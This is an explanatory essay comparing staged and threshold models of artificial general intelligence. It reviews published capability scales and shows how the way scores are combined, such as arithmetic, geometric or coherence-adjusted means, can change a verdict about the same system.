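# Is general intelligence a series of stages or a single threshold? Two models and the order in which abilities arrive

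## What do the staged and threshold models claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the cognitive tasks people can do. Cognitive tasks are those that need no body, such as drafting a contract, proving a theorem or planning a journey. Some researchers think general intelligence comes in degrees, so that AI systems approach it level by level. Others think it is a single property that a system either has or lacks. Which view is right affects how much a developer can learn about the next system by studying the present one.

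### The basic terms

Psychologists used the term "general intelligence" long before computer scientists did. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind this pattern *g*, or general intelligence. This finding describes how scores vary among people, not what a mind must be able to do. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers argue about general intelligence largely without reference to the work on human testing. They usually use the phrase to mean the ability to handle many kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones.

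Definitions of AGI differ on which tasks count and which people set the standard. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, compares nine of them. One defines AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Another, from OpenAI's charter, defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This second test is harder in one way, because the machine has to outperform people, and easier in another, because abilities people aren't paid for don't count.

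The term *human level* has the same problem. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that the term has no fixed reference point because people vary so much in education, culture and access to tools, and that there is no agreed way to combine their abilities. This is a good objection to the term used alone, but a weaker one to a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same tasks as the machine.

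Three more terms recur throughout. A *capability* is something a system can do to a stated standard, by any mechanism. *Performance* is how well a system does a task, usually compared with people. For most of their scale, Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a machine's English prose with that of fluent, literate adults. *Generality* is how wide a range of tasks a system can do to a given standard. A system can easily be high in one and low in the other. The chess program Stockfish beats every human, but only at one game. The chatbots of 2023 would attempt almost any task, and Morris and colleagues estimated that they did most tasks about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better.

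### The two models

The staged model claims that general intelligence comes in degrees or levels that can be ordered. The best-known example is the DeepMind team's set of levels, which was inspired by the levels of driving automation. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) argues more broadly for thinking in degrees. It argues that treating intelligence as a single threshold leads people to dismiss machines that do not resemble us and to accept too quickly those that imitate us well. It recommends placing a bacterium, a crow, a child and a language model in different regions of one large space of competences, and measuring where each of them lies.

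In the threshold model, a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and gaining it is a qualitative change. Defenders of the model often compare general intelligence to universal computation, where a machine either can run any program or cannot. They take general intelligence to be the ability to form new concepts in any domain and to make plans with them. A system without this ability may have a great many specialised skills, but adding more does not by itself make it generally intelligent.

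The two models differ most clearly about systems just short of human level. Suppose a developer builds a system that falls slightly below a human baseline on a wide range of tasks. If the staged model is right, this system is a somewhat worse version of the one that will reach the baseline. It makes more mistakes and handles fewer kinds of task, but most of what the developer learns from testing it will apply to its successor. If the threshold model is right, the system may be a misleading guide to its successor. Its scores could depend on skills that fail on new kinds of problems, and the successor could work differently inside, so that safety methods that suited the old system fail on the new one.

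High test scores do not settle which description fits. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* recounts François Chollet's 2019 argument that benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems) measure skill, and that a system with enough training data can acquire skill without any general reasoning ability. Defenders of the threshold model add that the crucial mechanism might be weak when it first appears, with the system still relying mostly on old habits, so that the visible leap comes later. This is a reasonable claim about a new mechanism, but it makes the model harder to test, since a weak general intelligence and a very good collection of special skills would look much alike from outside.

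OpenAI has moved from something like the threshold model to something like the staged one. According to its *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company once expected AGI to arrive in a discontinuous moment, when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It therefore treated early systems with more caution than their apparent power called for, and at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It now regards the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems, and releases systems step by step to learn from each. This change shows that a developer's choice of model can determine what it counts as safe, though it isn't evidence about how intelligence works.

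### Three things people call a threshold

Much of the argument goes astray because "threshold" can mean at least three things.

A *definitional line* is a standard that somebody chooses. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains and adapts human tests to each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. A line like this can be useful even if nothing special happens to a system when it crosses. More facts about the system will not always settle whether it has crossed. In 2023, researchers announced that they had seen "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), supporters and critics of the claim largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

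A *mechanism threshold* is a change in how a system works. At some point in training, a system that had only separate skills might develop a component that can build and use new concepts in any domain. Whether this happens is a factual question that doesn't depend on how anyone defines AGI. Whether the threshold model is correct depends on whether a threshold of this kind exists.

A *consequence threshold* is a point at which a system's effects on the world change sharply, and it need not be near human level. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) points out that an AI system does not have to match every human capability to become very useful or very dangerous, only surpass enough of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models and checked by the researchers,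 likewise warns that dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity may arrive before AGI, however AGI is defined. Consequences can also come long after a technology is first adopted. The same report cites research on the electrification of American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption, though it cautions that software spreads much faster than electric motors did.

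A person can accept one of these thresholds and reject the other two. For example, an official deciding when an AI developer must report to the government might choose a score of 90% on some broad test, because the rule has to specify a number. The official may also believe that systems scoring 89% and 91% work the same way and will have much the same effect on the country. In that case, the official accepts a definitional threshold but rejects the mechanism and consequence thresholds.

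It is also possible to have a consequence threshold without a mechanism threshold, and a little arithmetic shows how. Suppose that an AI system makes an improvement to itself of size 1, that this makes possible a further improvement of size r, then one of size r², and so on. For r below 1 the total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r).

The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 5 when r is 0.8, 10 when r is 0.9 and 100 when r is 0.99. At r = 1 it grows without limit. So r can rise gradually, with the same kind of machinery, and the outcome will still change enormously as r nears 1. Real self-improvement may look nothing like this sum, but a person can expect an abrupt change in the world without believing in one inside the machine.

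### The shape of progress and its speed

A further confusion is between how smooth progress is and how quick it is. Let C stand for a system's capability, E for the effort that has gone into building it (computing power, data, research) and t for time. Where progress is smooth, the rate at which capability grows is

dC/dt = (dC/dE) × (dE/dt).

The shape of progress depends on how C changes with E. It may be a slope, or it may contain a discontinuity, which is a jump much larger than expected from the earlier trend. Speed in calendar time also depends on dE/dt, the rate at which people add effort. Doubling that rate makes progress arrive sooner without changing its shape. For example, a score that rises one point a day for eighty days is smooth and quick, while a score that stays flat for twenty years and then gains eighty points in a week is abrupt, even though the gain took two decades to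 arrive.

In debates about "takeoff", the period in which AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, many writers say "slow" when they mean smooth. The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that smooth progress may well be faster in calendar time. If AI improves smoothly, moderately good systems help to build better ones along the way, whereas if the decisive ability comes in one late jump, AI contributes little to its own development until near the end. The argument assumes that partly capable systems speed up research, and how much they do so is an empirical question.

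The staged model also leaves open whether progress is stepped or gradual. Its levels might be separated by jumps, with flat stretches in between, or they might label parts of a steady climb, as "teenager" labels some years of steady growth. Morris and colleagues say that movement between their levels may be nonlinear and that the ability to learn new skills may speed it up. A scheme with levels can also include a two-way division. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that the DeepMind scheme grades performance finely but sorts generality into only two kinds, narrow and general.

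### Sloman's third position

In his 1984 essay "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman wanted researchers to describe the whole range of systems that behave, from the simplest upward. He thought it obvious that these systems include more than one sort of mind. He saw many separate discontinuities in the range, so he rejected both a smooth continuum and a single line dividing things with minds from things without.

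These are breaks between designs, which are not quite discontinuities in the sense of a jump above trend. A design either has a component or lacks it, and adding one may or may not produce a leap in performance. *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Sloman, 2008) describes several such components. One is an "alarm" that runs all the time and can interrupt everything else in an emergency, making an animal freeze or flee. Another lets a system keep information sealed off, without acting on it as true. Sloman's example is understanding a neighbour who believes in fairies at the bottom of the garden and wants to keep them happy, which requires representing the belief without adopting it. Sloman observes that the same component would also serve for telling stories, planning possible futures and reasoning about what might have been.

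So one addition to a design can make several abilities possible together, which is a little like what the threshold model describes, but there are many such additions and no single one is the threshold. One creature may have an excellent alarm and no way of representing a false belief, and a machine may have the reverse. For this reason Sloman advises against always reducing a comparison to a number or a single ranking. He prefers structured accounts of what each design does well and badly in various conditions, like a good consumer report. On this view, asking what a system "just short of human level" is like is an incomplete question unless one specifies in which respect it falls short.

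A model with enough discontinuities can fit almost any pattern of progress unless its proponents say in advance where the breaks lie and what each one makes possible. Sloman knew that most of this work remained to be done, and he called his own earlier survey of major design discontinuities partial and purely illustrative.

### The further claim about order

The staged model often includes a further claim, that abilities arrive in a set order. This claim is easy to miss because levels of performance on a single task are ordered by definition. A system whose performance rises steadily to the 90th percentile of skilled adults must first pass the 50th. Different abilities have no such order by definition, so it is a strong, substantive claim about minds to say that arithmetic must come before conversation, or planning before humour. Ten abilities can arrive one after another in 3,628,800 different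 orders, and a strict version of the claim allows only one of them.

The claim could fail even if all progress were gradual. Suppose two developers have systems that improve a little every day, but one trains mainly on mathematics and the other on conversation. After a year, the first system proves theorems but talks badly, while the second talks well but cannot prove much. The two have gained their abilities in different orders without either making a sudden jump. *Machine Psychometrics* describes a large space of competences, which allows for this because systems could acquire those competences in many orders. Morris and colleagues do not assume a fixed order either. They worry about what the order will turn out to be, and give the example of a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning.

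In the threshold model, by contrast, narrow skills may arrive in any order, but the abilities that depend on general intelligence should arrive close together, once the mechanism behind them is strong enough to use. Long gaps between those abilities would be evidence against the model. A single system that has a supposedly later ability but lacks an earlier one is enough to refute the claim that abilities arrive in a fixed order. The looser claim that they usually arrive in a certain order allows some exceptions, so testing it requires comparing many systems on the same abilities.

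## How do published schemes divide the path into levels?

Published scales of AI progress differ in what they measure. Some compare a system's performance with people's, others look at the kinds of task it can do, and at least one requires it to improve itself. A system can therefore rank high on one scale and low on another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes this point about rival definitions of AGI, which it treats as different quantities rather than different estimates of one quantity.

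### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues start from six principles, which they drew from the nine definitions they had compared:

1. Judge what a system can do, not how it does it.
2. Count both generality and performance.
3. Include cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but do not require physical ones.
4. Ask what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to use.
5. Test it on tasks that people value in real life, even where these are harder to score.
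6. Describe the path to AGI, not only an endpoint.

The first principle excludes consciousness from the definition, along with the issue that divides the staged and threshold models. A developer who follows it can record that a system has risen a level, but not whether the system began to work differently along the way. Someone who believes in a mechanism threshold could accept the whole scheme and still hold that the threshold lies between two of its levels.

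The third principle comes closer to the threshold model. Metacognition means knowing about one's own thinking and being able to monitor and correct it. Morris and colleagues use the word more loosely, to cover learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help and modelling what other people think. They treat these abilities as prerequisites for generality, partly because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. But they leave open whether a system must pass metacognitive tests to count as general. If it must, simply counting the tasks it passes is the wrong way to grade its generality.

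The levels form a grid, with rows for performance and columns for narrow and general systems. Morris and colleagues gave the examples below for 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator | people doing online piecework |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
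| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none yet |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none yet |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaFold | none yet |

Applying the cut-offs takes judgement, although they look exact. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw. By their own rule, they should have compared it with people who have the skill, which is a much harder test. They add that ordinary users, who struggled to write good prompts, might get only Competent results from it, but the higher rating still stands under the fourth principle.

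The steps also differ in size. If skill follows a normal distribution, the distance from the 50th percentile to the 90th is about 1.3 standard deviations, and from the 90th to the 99th about 1.0. The best of a million skilled people would be roughly 2.5 standard deviations above the 99th percentile, so the last step is the longest. The cut-offs are round numbers that need not correspond to any change in the mind being measured.

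### How many tasks are "most" tasks?

A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues decline to specify what percentage counts as "most". They expect it to be very high but probably not 100%, since people with general intelligence also fail at some things.

Without a number for "most", two assessors could agree on every test result and still place a system two levels apart. Suppose a system attempts 100 tasks and performs at level 1 on 15 of them, level 2 on 25, level 3 on 40 and level 4 on 20. It reaches at least level 2 on 85 tasks, at least level 3 on 60, and level 4 on 20. If "most" means more than half, the system is an Expert AGI. If it means 80%, the system is Competent, and if it means 90%, the system is Emerging.

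The choice of percentage made no difference for the chatbots of September 2023. Morris and colleagues judged systems such as ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 to be Competent at some tasks, including short essays and simple coding, but Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and questions of fact. Because the chatbots were Competent at only a minority of tasks, they failed even the 50% version of the rule and were placed at level 1. This was an informed estimate, since the researchers had no standard set of tasks to run, and their paper does not propose one.

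Later writers have tended to repeat this placement without testing it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, report that systems of about 2024 reach only Emerging AGI on the DeepMind scale. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* repeated in 2026 that no public system had reached the Competent level. Morris and colleagues have since revised their text and renamed level 4 (formerly "Virtuoso"), but the placement is still dated September 2023. It is a judgement about that year's chatbots and a poor guide to systems three years newer.

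The labels cause some confusion. Levels 1 to 4 in the general column all have "AGI" in their names, so a chatbot little better than an unskilled person counts as a kind of AGI. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI is closest to what many earlier writers meant by "AGI", but they match the definition in OpenAI's charter to Exceptional AGI, two levels higher.

### Degrees of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the grid's two columns for generality because forecasters need to know how broad a system is before predicting its effects. They propose five levels above zero. An agent at G.1 masters one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer its ability even to closely related tasks. At G.2 it masters a family of similar tasks, and at G.3 it works across domains that call on different abilities, such as language and logic. At G.4 it covers most human cognitive domains, and at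 G.5 it covers all.

The objection is fair. Stockfish plays only chess, while AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go, yet both occupy the same cell of the DeepMind grid. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, Stockfish would be at G.1 and AlphaZero at G.2. Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which can be wider or narrower, but their two columns leave out differences in range that matter under that definition.

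Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale has the opposite fault. It grades breadth without fixing a standard of performance, using words such as "mastery" but no human baseline. They put ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3, or "multiple task domain mastery", although Morris and colleagues rated chatbots of that period as only Emerging at most tasks. A count of domains means little unless the scale defines the boundaries of each domain and how well a system must perform in it.

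Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AI agents from 0 to 5 on generality and three other dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction, efficacy is the power to affect an environment, and goal complexity is how involved a goal the agent can pursue.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
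| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Waymo car ranks above ChatGPT-3.5 on three dimensions and below it on the fourth, so neither is the more advanced agent overall. Sloman's advice against reducing comparisons to a single ranking applies here. Some of the scores also depend on a system's surroundings. If an engineer connects a chatbot to a web browser and a payment system, its efficacy rises even though the underlying model has not changed.

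### Levels that differ in kind

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scale, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward ‘Human-Level’ Problem Solving* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels as Chatbots, Reasoners, Agents, Innovators and Organizations. A chatbot can hold a conversation. According to PYMNTS, a reasoner solves problems as well as a person with a doctorate, and an agent can spend several days acting for a user. An innovator contributes to invention, and a system at the top level can do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI placed itself at level 1 and believed it was close to level 2.

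A higher level in the DeepMind scheme means doing the same tasks better, while on OpenAI's scale it means doing something different. OpenAI's scale therefore seems to include the strong claim about order, that reasoning comes before extended action and extended action before invention. But OpenAI may have intended something more modest, such as a plan for its own products, in which case the order would reflect what the company meant to build next. The public reports don't make clear which it intended.

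The levels also use different units. Level 2 refers to a person's education, level 3 to a length of time and level 5 to a social institution. The short definitions leave it unclear whether a system that worked for three days but did the job badly would count as an agent. Level 4 is also loosely worded. Axios describes it as AI that can aid in invention, while PYMNTS describes it as AI that can develop innovations, which is a much higher standard.

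OpenAI chose these levels, and Quartz reported that the company's leaders could change them after hearing from employees, investors and the board. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on the scale, since the company exists to build it and none of the five levels is called AGI.

This omission was awkward because a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. The five levels would have been little help to a court in deciding when the clause applied. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) followed the clause through the company's announcements and noted that it appeared to end on 27 April 2026.

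Other writers have built scales on different properties. One popular four-type scheme ends in self-awareness. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, sorts systems by how much people have to tune their hyperparameters, which are settings that engineers normally choose, such as model size or learning speed. Narrow systems have many of these settings. Automated systems use other algorithms to tune them, though those algorithms have settings too. Adaptive systems would have none, and general systems would also form their own goals.

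Kriuk accepts that large language models handle an enormous range of tasks, but argues that making them larger has done almost nothing to let them change their own structure. A model could therefore rise several levels on the DeepMind scale while hardly moving on Kriuk's, without either scale measuring progress wrongly. But hyperparameters are a strange basis for a path to general intelligence, since a person could use a finished system for years without caring how many settings its engineers adjusted.

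### Numeric gates

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, objects that the popular schemes describe levels without providing a way to test for them. Chojecki's alternative is modelled on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they can extract. The new scale scores an AI system from 0 to 1 on ten axes, including autonomy, generality, planning, memory, self-revision and economic throughput, and sets numeric requirements for each level.

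AAI-0 is scripted office automation, and AAI-1 is an agent built on a language model. An AAI-2 system must improve itself in at least one domain for seven days in a row. It must also keep 80% of its original score for a week, without human repairs, while the software around it changes. AAI-3, or "baby AGI", requires a planning score of 0.7 and the ability to find and install a new kind of tool that measurably helps. AAI-4, full AGI, requires a planning score of 0.9 and parity with human professionals across every family of tasks. AAI-5 is superintelligence.

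Chojecki also combines the ten scores into one index, using a weighted geometric mean:

C = (x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × x₁₀^w₁₀)^(1/W).

Here each x is the score on one axis, each w is its weight, and W is the sum of the weights. Uneven scores pull this mean below the ordinary average. With equal weights, a system that scores 0.9 on nine axes and 0.1 on the tenth has an ordinary average of 0.82 but a geometric mean of 0.72. A zero on any weighted axis makes the index zero.

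This has an odd result near the bottom of the scale. The gates for AAI-0 and AAI-1 both set self-revision at zero, so every system at those levels has an index of zero, however good its other scores are. Suppose one of them scores 0.6 on the other nine axes and then begins to revise itself very slightly, for a self-revision score of 0.05. Chojecki's default weights give self-revision 1.5 out of a total of 10, so the index becomes

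0.6^0.85 × 0.05^0.15 ≈ 0.41.

A tiny change in the system has moved the index from 0 to 0.41. The jump comes from the formula, but a reader who saw only the index might think the machine had crossed a mechanism threshold. The gates have a similar effect. A system that matched professionals at every task but never modified itself could not rise above AAI-1.

The cut-offs between Chojecki's levels are precise, but they are chosen rather than natural breaks, and Chojecki does not claim otherwise. They are defaults that particular fields may tighten, and the paper describes the levels as "intentionally coarse". Chojecki has not scored any real system. The paper outlines a benchmark without supplying the tasks, and its illustrative results use synthetic numbers.

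The paper includes a theorem that an AAI-3 system will reach AAI-5 in finite time under certain assumptions. One assumption is that each axis score x rises by at least some fixed amount ρ per unit of resources until it reaches its threshold θ, which takes at most (θ − x)/ρ units. For example, a planning score that starts at 0.7 and gains at least 0.01 per unit will reach 0.9 within 20 units. The reasoning is sound, but it won't persuade someone who doubts that baby AGI leads to superintelligence, because the theorem assumes what they doubt, that the scores will keep rising at some minimum rate.

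### The comparison with self-driving cars

Morris and colleagues took the idea of levels from the Society of Automotive Engineers, whose scale of driving automation also runs from 0 to 5. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary, the human does all the driving at level 0, and the car assists with one function at level 1. At level 2, the car combines several functions, but the driver must stay engaged. A level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, but a driver must be ready to take over. A level 4 car can drive without a driver in specific conditions, and a level 5 car can do so anywhere.

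The comparison is partly right, because the driving levels gave engineers and officials a common vocabulary for arguing about a particular kind of car rather than about whether cars were "self-driving". Morris and colleagues want the same for AGI, and they list risks for each level. They expect Expert AGI to displace workers in one industry after another, and they think extreme risks are most likely to emerge at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels. This is a reasonable guess about typical systems, but it could mislead a regulator about an uneven one. Their own rule allows a system that is Emerging overall to perform much better on a few tasks, and those tasks might be the dangerous ones.

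Each step in the driving levels also changes what the person in the driver's seat has to do. The software may improve a little every week, but a driver who must watch the road still has different duties from a passenger who may sleep. Under the DeepMind levels, no one's duties change in a comparable way when a system passes the 90th percentile of skilled adults.

The analogy fails in other ways. Driving is one activity, and Morris and colleagues would class even a level 5 car as narrow AI. The driving levels also describe how car and driver share the work, not how well the car drives, so they are a better match for a scale of autonomy. Morris and colleagues have a separate scale for that, which runs from "No AI" to "AI as an Agent", and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the driving levels for the same purpose. The top level of an autonomy scale need not be the goal. People may want an ordinary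 car for driving lessons or for pleasure, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue against full autonomy for AI agents except under tight limits on what they can do and affect.

Cars also show how a developer might skip a level. A company can build a taxi that needs no driver within one city without ever having sold a car that hands control back to its driver. In the DeepMind scheme, every Expert system also meets the Competent standard, so a developer can skip Competent only by following an Emerging release with an Expert one. Under OpenAI's levels, a single system could meet a higher level without meeting the one below it. It might handle a week of travel bookings and invoices but fail at doctoral physics, which would fit the description of an agent but not of a reasoner. One such general-purpose system would refute a strict reading of OpenAI's order.

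Even when no system skips a level, the level numbers show only the order of the levels, not the distance between them. Morris and colleagues warn that progress between levels may be nonlinear, so a forecaster who knows that systems took two years to go from level 1 to level 2 cannot assume they will take two more to reach level 3. Chojecki suggests making the steps equal by requiring each level to multiply the odds C/(1 − C) by a fixed number. If that number were 3, the index would go from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.9. Chojecki keeps this rule optional up to AAI-4. Even if every assessor adopted it, equal steps in odds would not necessarily take equal effort or time.

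## Can uneven abilities be combined into one verdict?

Most AI systems are much better at some things than at others, and researchers often call this uneven profile "jagged". To turn it into a yes-or-no answer about AGI, someone has to decide which abilities count, how to combine the scores and what result is high enough. Changing any of these decisions can change the answer for the same system.

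### Ten abilities and one total

*A Definition of AGI*, published by Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, is a prominent attempt to combine uneven abilities into one verdict. It starts from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues based ten domains on the broad abilities and made each worth 10 points. A system with all 100 points counts as AGI.

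| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from recognising letters to composing prose | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | unfamiliar problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
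| Long-term memory storage | learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling facts fluently without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The zeros for memory storage come from questions that most people find easy, such as the name of somebody they met yesterday or an address they heard that morning. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, expected ordinary engineering to close most of GPT-5's other gaps. They thought storage would need a breakthrough, roughly as big as the one that produced the first reasoning models. (Khoja also worked on the definition.)

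These scores are now old. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in September, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a paper from November, still relied on the same figures. The 57% is therefore a poor guide to how far the best systems are from AGI today.

The scores are also less exact than they look. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and they expect different graders to reach somewhat different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that a test of some ability in people may measure something else in a machine. For example, repeating a string of digits shows how much a person can hold in mind, but a language model still has the digits in its input.

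The 100% line is also stricter than the paper's informal definition, which requires a system only to match a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a full score represents someone who has mastered everything the tests cover, but many well-educated adults can't keep a beat. A deaf professor could lose all ten points for auditory processing. She obviously has general intelligence, so a system that scores below 100% could presumably have it too.

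### Averages and weakest links

Write x₁, x₂, …, x₁₀ for a system's ten scores, each from 0 to 100. Here are three ways to combine them:

arithmetic mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀)/10

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₀)^(1/10)

minimum = the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, x₁₀

Suppose an even system scores 60 on all ten abilities, while an uneven system scores 100 on six and 0 on four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 60. The geometric mean and the minimum are also 60 for the even system, but both are 0 for the uneven one.

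Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, which treats abilities as substitutes, so ten extra points in mathematics make up for ten lost in memory. Using the lowest score instead would treat every ability as indispensable. Hendrycks and colleagues have some sympathy with this second view, comparing a mind to an engine whose worst part limits its power. They concede that their total "could be misleading", because a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside it.

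Whether abilities can substitute for one another is partly an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Engineers make up for missing long-term memory by putting whole documents or codebases into a model's input, and they reduce invented facts by connecting the model to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long inputs are expensive to process and fail on work that builds up over weeks. They may be right, but long inputs can still substitute for memory on a task that takes an afternoon. The right way to combine scores therefore depends on the job. A company that wants a contract translated can ignore a low score on spatial navigation. It would have to consider memory if it wanted the system to work as a colleague for the next two years.

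The choice between the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum does not affect which systems get full marks. No ability can score above 100, so each rule gives 100 only when every ability scores 100. The choice does affect how close other systems are to full marks, and which systems pass a line set below 100. For example, Khoja and Hiscott give a forecast for the first public model to score above 95%. Under the arithmetic mean, a system could pass that line with 100 on nine abilities and 51 on the tenth.

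The ceiling on each score also limits how far one ability can compensate for another. According to Khoja and Hiscott, GPT-5 reads, writes and calculates much faster than people. It still scores only 3 out of 10 for speed, because it gets no extra credit for being faster than people and is slow at tasks that involve images, sound or using a computer.

Weights matter as well. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score in which sensing and movement count for half:

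generality = 0.5 × (average cognitive score) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score).

Each score in this formula is 0, 0.5 or 1. A program with perfect cognitive scores and no body would get 0.5, and so would a physically skilled robot that could not reason at all. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch, so the bodiless program could reach 100% on their scale.

How a scheme divides the mind into abilities can matter even more than how it weights them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* notes that an older version of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treated memory storage and retrieval as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same, GPT-5's 0 for storage and 40 for retrieval (on the 100-point scale) would have become a single 20. Its arithmetic mean, now over nine abilities, would rise only slightly, from 57 to 61, but its geometric mean would rise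 from 0 to about 54, even though its abilities had not changed. A rule that heavily penalizes zeros is only as reliable as the list of abilities it uses, and psychologists have revised theirs more than once.

### The coherence-adjusted score

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean because it lets strong abilities hide the complete absence of others. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate competence in every essential ability, and proposes a score that falls when a profile is uneven. On this score GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 drops to 24%. (Fourati starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published figure.)

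The method uses a family of averages called power means:

M(p) = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x₁₀^p)/10)^(1/p).

The number p controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is harsher still, and as p falls without limit it approaches the minimum. Fourati doesn't pick a single value. The coherence-adjusted score is the average of M(p) over every p from −1 to 1:

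score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1.

| p | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Coherence-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 27 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 50 | 58 | 24 |

A reader can roughly check the last column by averaging the five values, counting the first and last as half. For GPT-5 this gives (0 + 0 + 16 + 50 + 29)/4, or about 24.

GPT-5's profile contains a zero, which would normally make its geometric mean 0. The table gives 16 because Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks to keep the formula from breaking down. The result depends heavily on that replacement value. Using one thousandth would give about 31, and using one billionth would give about 8.

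The coherence-adjusted score is less sensitive to the exact size of a tiny floor, but it rises sharply when an ability first exceeds zero. If GPT-5 had scored 1 out of 100 for memory storage instead of 0, its arithmetic mean would have risen by a tenth of a point, and its coherence-adjusted score would have risen from about 24 to about 36. Fourati regards such large gains from small improvements in the weakest ability as a strength, since they direct attention to bottlenecks. But they are a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know whether progress is smooth, because a graph of the score, like one of Chojecki's index, could show a leap that came entirely from the formula.

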